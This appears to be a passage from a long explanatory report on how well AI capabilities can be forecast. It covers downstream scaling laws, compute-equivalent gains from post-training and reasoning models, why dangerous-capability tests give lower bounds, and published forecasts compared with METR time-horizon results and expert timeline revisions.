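At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by keeping more things constant. For their main experiments they used one training recipe, one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and 20 training tokens for every parameter. They then related the score directly to the training computation C:

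−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that guessing counted as zero. The formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming score.

It also shows how a simple law can look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model gets 1% of the answers right. Each tenfold increase in computation then reduces −ln(Q) by 37%, and the score rises from 1% to 5%, 16%, 31%, 48% and 63%. The same law holds at every step, but someone who had seen only the first two scores might conclude that the ability was nearly absent.

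The team fitted the curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, but the scores were so low that this was 13% of the actual score.

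Predicting the score directly worked better than predicting an intermediate quantity first, as Meta had done for Llama 3. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues think that the second step amplifies the errors of the first.

Their success doesn't contradict the finding that 28 of 46 tasks scaled irregularly, because Lourie, Hu and Cho examined what happens when the text, the prompts and the validation data vary, while the Apple team kept those fixed. The Apple team also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, because small scores fluctuated too much. This helps make the curve accurate, but it removes the part where an ability first appears. The team found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differed from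 task to task.

The curves also depended on the training text. Models trained only on C4 still improved predictably on eight of the benchmarks but stayed at chance in programming and mathematics. The team did not test whether the curves hold after post-training.

### Forecasts from a run in progress

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict models' scores. They trained it on records of how scores on 66 tasks changed during each of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest.

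The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve relating score to loss. The comparison favored the curve, because the researchers supplied it with the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. The network was trained on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but it also beat the curve on larger models, with up to 12 billion, and on 13 tasks left out of its training. Its error was largest on BoolQ, at 5.3 points, and smallest on HellaSwag, at 0.5.

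The network also outputs an uncertainty range with each prediction, which the Apple team's formula does not. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve. About nine tenths of its advantage over the curve came from using earlier scores on the same task, so it cannot help a developer who hasn't started training.

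Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a predictive signal in models that can't yet solve a problem. They had each model read a solution written by a person or a stronger model, and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that would never find the solution by itself may still recognise the next step after seeing the previous ones. The researchers calculated 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on common tokens.

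They used these proxies to rank 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult reasoning tests. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. They chose and weighted the proxies using the scores of some of the models on four of the tests, which a developer with no scores could not do, and measured the correlation on the other two.

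In a second experiment they predicted the scores of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published its intermediate versions. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and applied them to the end of the run, at 1.4 million steps. The table gives the errors in percentage points for curves based on a proxy, on the loss and on the amount of training:

| Task | Proxy | Loss | Amount of training |
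|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy was clearly better on average, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten tasks. On OpenBookQA it did far worse than a curve based only on the amount of training. There is no obvious way to know beforehand which predictor to trust for a particular task. A forecast based on the loss or a proxy also needs that measure's final value. The proxies were fairly predictable, with an average error of about 3% of their range when the researchers extrapolated to four times the training. These results all come from one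 model, and Patel and colleagues did not test whether the curves carry over from small models to large ones.

Language models can make such forecasts themselves. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on 682 real training runs. Each model received the first fifth of a run's curve, along with the settings and a description or code, and had to predict the rest. Most of the curves showed either loss or, in reinforcement learning, reward, which is closer to a task score than loss is. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about a third of the error from assuming no further change. A curve-fitting program that used only the early part of each curve did almost as well. On the noisier reward curves, the best language model's error was 57% of the error from assuming no change, compared with 87% for the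 best curve-fitting program in the main comparison.

Knowledge of training helped most when the early curve was uninformative. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part of training that the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs, whereas picking the run that was ahead in the visible part was right 46% of the time. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

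### Averages, rankings and single tasks

Predicted rankings have remained accurate over the largest increases in scale. Patel and colleagues also used their proxies to compare 25 collections of training text. They predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model, using tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation, and were right for more than 85% of the pairs. Predicting equally well from the tiny models' test scores would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation. But "better" meant a higher average over ten tasks, and they predicted only the ranking, not how high the scores would be.

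A developer comparing two model designs trained on the same text may not need to forecast task scores. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. The better design is then the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, whatever abilities come with that loss. This does not hold if the training text changes, and Lourie and colleagues still regard scaling laws for task scores as unreliable.

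Averages over many tasks are smoother than single scores. Gadre's group had found clear trends when it averaged over dozens of tasks, even though scores on most of the individual tasks in the same results were irregular. Such averages help in deciding whether a larger model is worth its cost, but they can hide a change on a single task that matters for safety. If a model went from complete failure to complete success on one of 46 tasks, the average would rise by only about two points, which is no more than the typical error of the best forecasts. Similarly, regulators limit the temperature at the hottest point of a reactor's cladding because the average could look safe while some tubes were failing.

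The recent forecasts for single tasks were off by about two points on average, and by five to seven points on the worst tasks, over a five- to eighteenfold increase in training. OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase, but only on selected problems. The formulas require scores above chance, and the learned predictor requires data from the start of the run. Of the newer methods, the proxies come closest to detecting an ability before it shows up in the scores, because small models differ in how well they follow a solution they could not write. So far the proxies have shown which training text is likely to produce a better model, but not how large a model must be to solve the problem on its own.

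## Gains after pretraining: prompting, tools and reasoning training

The Apple team's curves predict how a base model, meaning a model straight after pretraining, will score, but people seldom use a model in that state. Prompts, tools, longer answers and further training all change what a base model can do, so it has no single level of ability to predict.

A prompt alone can outweigh a large difference in model size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with a few solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter model did without any. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects results like this from other researchers' papers and converts them into a common measure.

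### Gains measured in training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a test of general knowledge. To compare such gains, Davidson's team asked how much additional pretraining would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach it. Then

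compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The larger GPT-3 model took 26 times as much computation to train as the smaller one, so the solved examples helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

Most of the team's figures are minimums of this kind, because it ran no experiments of its own. For the others, it assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation. For example, one way of checking mathematical solutions raised a score by 8 points, while a model with 200 times as much pretraining scored 20 points higher. Under that assumption, the checking was equivalent to about 200^(8/20), or 8, times as much pretraining.

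| Technique | Measured on | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the reasoning | Mathematical word problems | About 9 | None |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Factual and mathematical questions | More than 20 | 0.1% |
| The same tools | Translation | 1 (no gain) | 0.1% |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | 0.05% |
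| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | Human preference between answers | More than 3,900 | 0.3% |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in pretraining would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. The additional training usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, although some techniques made each answer 100 or 200 times as expensive.

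Davidson and colleagues described several weaknesses in the conversion. It assumes that the larger model in the comparison was trained efficiently. The figure of 9 for written reasoning comes from Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size, the same fault that Hoffmann's group found in Gopher. A better-trained model would have scored higher, making the technique look less valuable. The team found smaller gains when it repeated the estimate with newer models.

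A very high figure may also mean only that extra pretraining hardly helps with the task. For one combination of techniques on a hard mathematics test, the logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the team admitted that some of its results looked implausible. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as browsing the web. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. A gain measured on one size of model may not hold for another, and multiplying the gains from two techniques does not reliably give their combined gain. The team put little trust in any single estimate, but thought that together the estimates showed cheap techniques matching a ten- or hundredfold increase in pretraining.

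METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps, on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's post-training had raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts and tools, but these added less, and the difference could have been due to chance. This suggested that a model its developer had post-trained competently might be hard to improve much further.

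### From GPT-4o to o1

Six months later OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers call such systems reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions:

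| Model and method | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single answer | 9.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.1% |
| o1, single answer | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a scoring program | 93% | – |

(The announcement's text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%.) The last three rows describe one model, whose AIME score varies by almost 20 points depending on how much computation it uses per question. Taking the most common of 64 answers helped o1 more than GPT-4o on AIME, but less on GPQA. So the value of even a simple, familiar technique depended on the model and the test.

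The comparison is imperfect because o1 and GPT-4o may not share a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides a better one. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers in the required format. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers combined several answers to each question. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), this training used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

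After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and performance jumped. Anyone extending the curve from the earlier steps would have missed the jump unless they knew about the planned change and its effect.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2025, applies the compute-equivalent measure to these models. It fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining computation to scores, then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining would have matched the reasoning model's score. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Some of the gain came from longer answers rather than from training. For Anthropic's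 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain to each, on the uncertain assumption that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

The gains were also uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 scored only modestly on them. In Epoch AI's collection, reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks but raised scores on most by more than five points. It helped a lot in mathematics and very little in creative writing, perhaps because a program can check and reward mathematical answers. But this explanation doesn't fit every case, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it was still hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a particular benchmark.

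### What people expected before o1

Researchers had published the benefits of the main ingredients, which were written reasoning, choosing among many answers and training a model on solutions that an automatic check had confirmed. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap improvements would continue and noted that larger models often gained more from them, but they did not say how large the next gain would be or when it would come. In a follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast the size of such gains but warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

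METR's result suggested smaller gains, but METR had tested only modest efforts by outsiders, whereas OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI published smooth curves showing how o1's AIME accuracy rose with more training and with more computation per answer, but it released them with the model, so they describe the result rather than forecast it.

### Further gains in 2025 and 2026

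In May 2025 DeepSeek updated its reasoning model, R1. *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google*, in The Decoder, reports that the company kept the original architecture but used better algorithms and more computing power. DeepSeek reported that accuracy rose from 70.0% to 87.5% on AIME 2025 and from 41.7% to 79.4% on HMMT, both mathematics competitions, and from 8.5% to 17.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

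American developers were also using more computation for this stage. Khatri's team reports that OpenAI's computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less total training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who looked only at training computation would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

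For the newest models, it is harder to tell where the gains come from. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two months later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. We can't tell from such scores how much of an improvement came from a better base model and how much from later training.

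### Extending a reinforcement-learning curve

Part of the gain is predictable once training is under way. Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the share of correct answers, R, to the computation used for reinforcement learning, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and B sets how steep the curve is. At C_mid the model has made half of its total gain. If B is 2, the model has made a fifth of the total gain at half of C_mid and four fifths at twice C_mid.

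In their largest experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three separate runs of the same method indicated that the estimated ceiling was uncertain by about two percentage points.

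Different training methods had different ceilings, and a method that led early could end up lower. One technical change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer can therefore use the curve to choose between methods without running each to the end, but not to predict the ceiling of a method that nobody has tried.

These extrapolations are much shorter than the thousandfold one behind OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4, and they are fitted to earlier data from the same run. The team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, and the method worked only when training was stable. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. AIME scores improved along with scores on the test questions, but the team did not use the formula to forecast AIME scores.

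*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one in which performance rises with the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to twice the computation covered by that data in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Most runs end long before the curve levels off, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate.

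### The best scores for a given amount of pretraining

A developer who has not yet trained anything needs a different kind of estimate. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how well the best post-trained models score for a given amount of pretraining, and whether that relationship stays the same over time. They did not address which technique would work.

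They collected scores for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below at any given amount of pretraining computation. They used this curve instead of the highest recorded score because a few odd results could have determined the maximum.

To see whether the curves lasted, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to one period and counted how many of the next period's models fell below it. The table gives their estimates for 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, from all the periods together:

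| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | From one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| BBH | Varied, difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
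| GPQA | Specialist science | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This regularity is useful but limited, since if 96% of models fall below the curve, twice as many exceed it as the researchers intended. Over all six benchmarks, the curves missed their target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. The researchers compared periods only over the range of computation that both covered, so their test shows that a curve can hold for a few months, but not that it can be extended to a larger model.

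In a separate analysis covering a longer period, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer pretraining may explain part of the rise, because they fixed the model's size but not its training computation. Still, training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, so the table's 53.9% for mathematics may already be far too low.

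Leaked test questions could have contributed too. The researchers looked for signs of this by comparing 90 models' scores on AIME 2025 with scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the exam did slightly better than expected, but the difference could have been chance.

Base models already scored close to the curve on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A forecaster can therefore expect post-training to improve knowledge less than the other two abilities. But the curves summarise the techniques used so far, and the team acknowledged that a new kind of training could move them. The team would detect such a change when new models began to exceed the old curve.

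### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test records what a model did with the prompts, tools and computation that the testers gave it. Provided the questions haven't leaked, the model can do at least that much. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing for dangerous abilities with the best available techniques and still treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggested a safety buffer, with developers taking precautions at a lower level of ability than the one they consider dangerous. METR proposed a similar margin, partly because someone might steal a model's weights and improve it. Some developers' safety policies now include one.

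A model's performance can depend heavily on how much computation it is allowed for each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on narrowly defined cybersecurity tasks and found that they solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of more than 10 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as failures. Some tasks required up to 50 million tokens, and the newest models did better still with more than 100 million.

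No computation budget is obviously large enough to show everything a model can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computation the models used, with no observed plateau.

Testers sometimes set a low limit deliberately. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens in one series of measurements so that it could compare results over time. AISI acknowledged that the cap held the models back. Without it, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate its intended measure, which was based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The published figures track progress fairly but understate what the models can do.

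A correct test result can also soon go out of date. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning, and a system built from it scored 77.9%. If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can do this kind of training without telling the people who tested the original.

### When someone changes the fuel

Reactor analyses also go out of date, and Westinghouse had to extend its own for high-burnup fuel. The engineers knew what was going to change and which parts of the calculation depended on it, so they could do the new analysis before anyone relied on it. An AI developer can find out the full effect of further training only by training the model and testing it again.

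A technique published by one laboratory can raise the abilities of models that other companies have already tested and released, whereas no discovery elsewhere makes the fuel in an existing reactor produce more heat. A reactor analysis also goes out of date unless someone updates it. Chernobyl's void coefficient rose because of what people did to the reactor, and its designers never worked out what the rise meant at low power.

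A loss-of-coolant calculation gives an upper bound on the cladding temperature, while a test of a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on the ability. A high score is good evidence that the danger exists, but a low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt or allow enough computation. Testers can add a safety margin, as Hanford's engineers did by adding tubes, but they can judge its size only from past gains, and estimates of those gains range from nothing to several thousandfold.

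## Published forecasts of AI progress compared with results

People who plan for AI often need to know what next year's models will do before anyone can test them. Many have published forecasts for specific dates, which are the closest equivalent in AI to the calculations that LOFT's analysts filed before a test. Most of these forecasters cannot see how developers train their models, so they have no scaling law to extrapolate. They usually predict the best score that any developer will reach by then, without specifying which model will reach it.

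### A survey of 421 forecasters

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

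| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
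| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point after a twentyfold rise in the score, but it was easier to make than the table suggests. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open, so anyone who answered after that had a much smaller increase to predict. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems and the model tested may not have been the best available.

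The forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Some forecasters had expected developers not to report high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others hadn't extended the existing trend.

The forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

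They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but a single event cannot establish that, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. The written explanations are better evidence of a mistake, because many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

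The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Because the report chooses and grades its own predictions, its 48% success rate is weak evidence of how predictable AI is in general.

### FrontierMath's hardest problems

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 48 problems, to FrontierMath. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the technology site QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, or six problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. With only 48 problems, one lucky answer raises the score by about two percentage points.

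Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath. A straight line through the scores from July 2025 and March 2026 would have reached about 63% by September, and an S-shaped curve through the same points about 79%. Both would have been too low, although the comparison is inexact because the test was revised.

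OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. This access could have inflated its models' scores, but the earlier results show no sign of it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI withheld, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores also varied widely among models of similar age, so even a perfect forecast of the best score would not have predicted how other models would do. The software company Vellum reproduces a table from OpenAI's announcement in which two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, scored 87.8% and 73.2%. Scores also depended on how people used a model. AgentWiki reports that the AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself scored 19%.

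### How METR measures the length of a task

A benchmark with a maximum score eventually stops measuring progress. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which can in principle keep rising. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. It then gives the model six tries at every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

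p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes on the task, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023.

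Extending both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives these horizons, in hours, for three later models:

| Model | Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.2 | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 | 6.1 | About 12 |

The seven-month trend was published before these models existed. It correctly implied that horizons would keep growing exponentially, but at that rate a 12-hour horizon would have arrived about 14 months later than it did. The faster trend fits GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 well, but METR estimated it after both had come out, so only Opus 4.6 tests it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with the faster trend but not with the slower one.

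Some people had expected a bigger jump. Ryan Greenblatt (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025) recalled reasonable arguments that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, somewhat faster than before but with no very large jumps. Over those months, extending the recent trend worked better than trying to predict the effect of a new kind of training.

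By contrast, a forecast for 2026 soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure to allow for the recent acceleration. Seven weeks later, she judged her forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By then, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also written a compiler and other large programs that would take a person weeks or months, though from very precise specifications.

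### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR could not have checked either of Cotra's numbers with the tasks it had. In March 2026 it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. Even if its true horizon was 90 minutes, the seven-month doubling trend would have predicted only 4.6 hours for Opus 4.6.

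The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is because if every task takes twice as long as METR thought, every horizon doubles and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

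The choice of tasks matters more. With the old set, METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in ability would produce a large increase in a model's measured time horizon, so a smooth line on METR's graph need not mean steady progress in ability.

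METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

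### Experts who moved their dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts dates for AI milestones and revises them every few months. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its dates had moved only slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

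On 10 November the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the contributors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

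Their main new evidence was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other forecasters had to take the central estimate largely on trust.

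Tom Davidson, who had led the work on compute-equivalent gains, also revised his views in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He shifted strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated earlier, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

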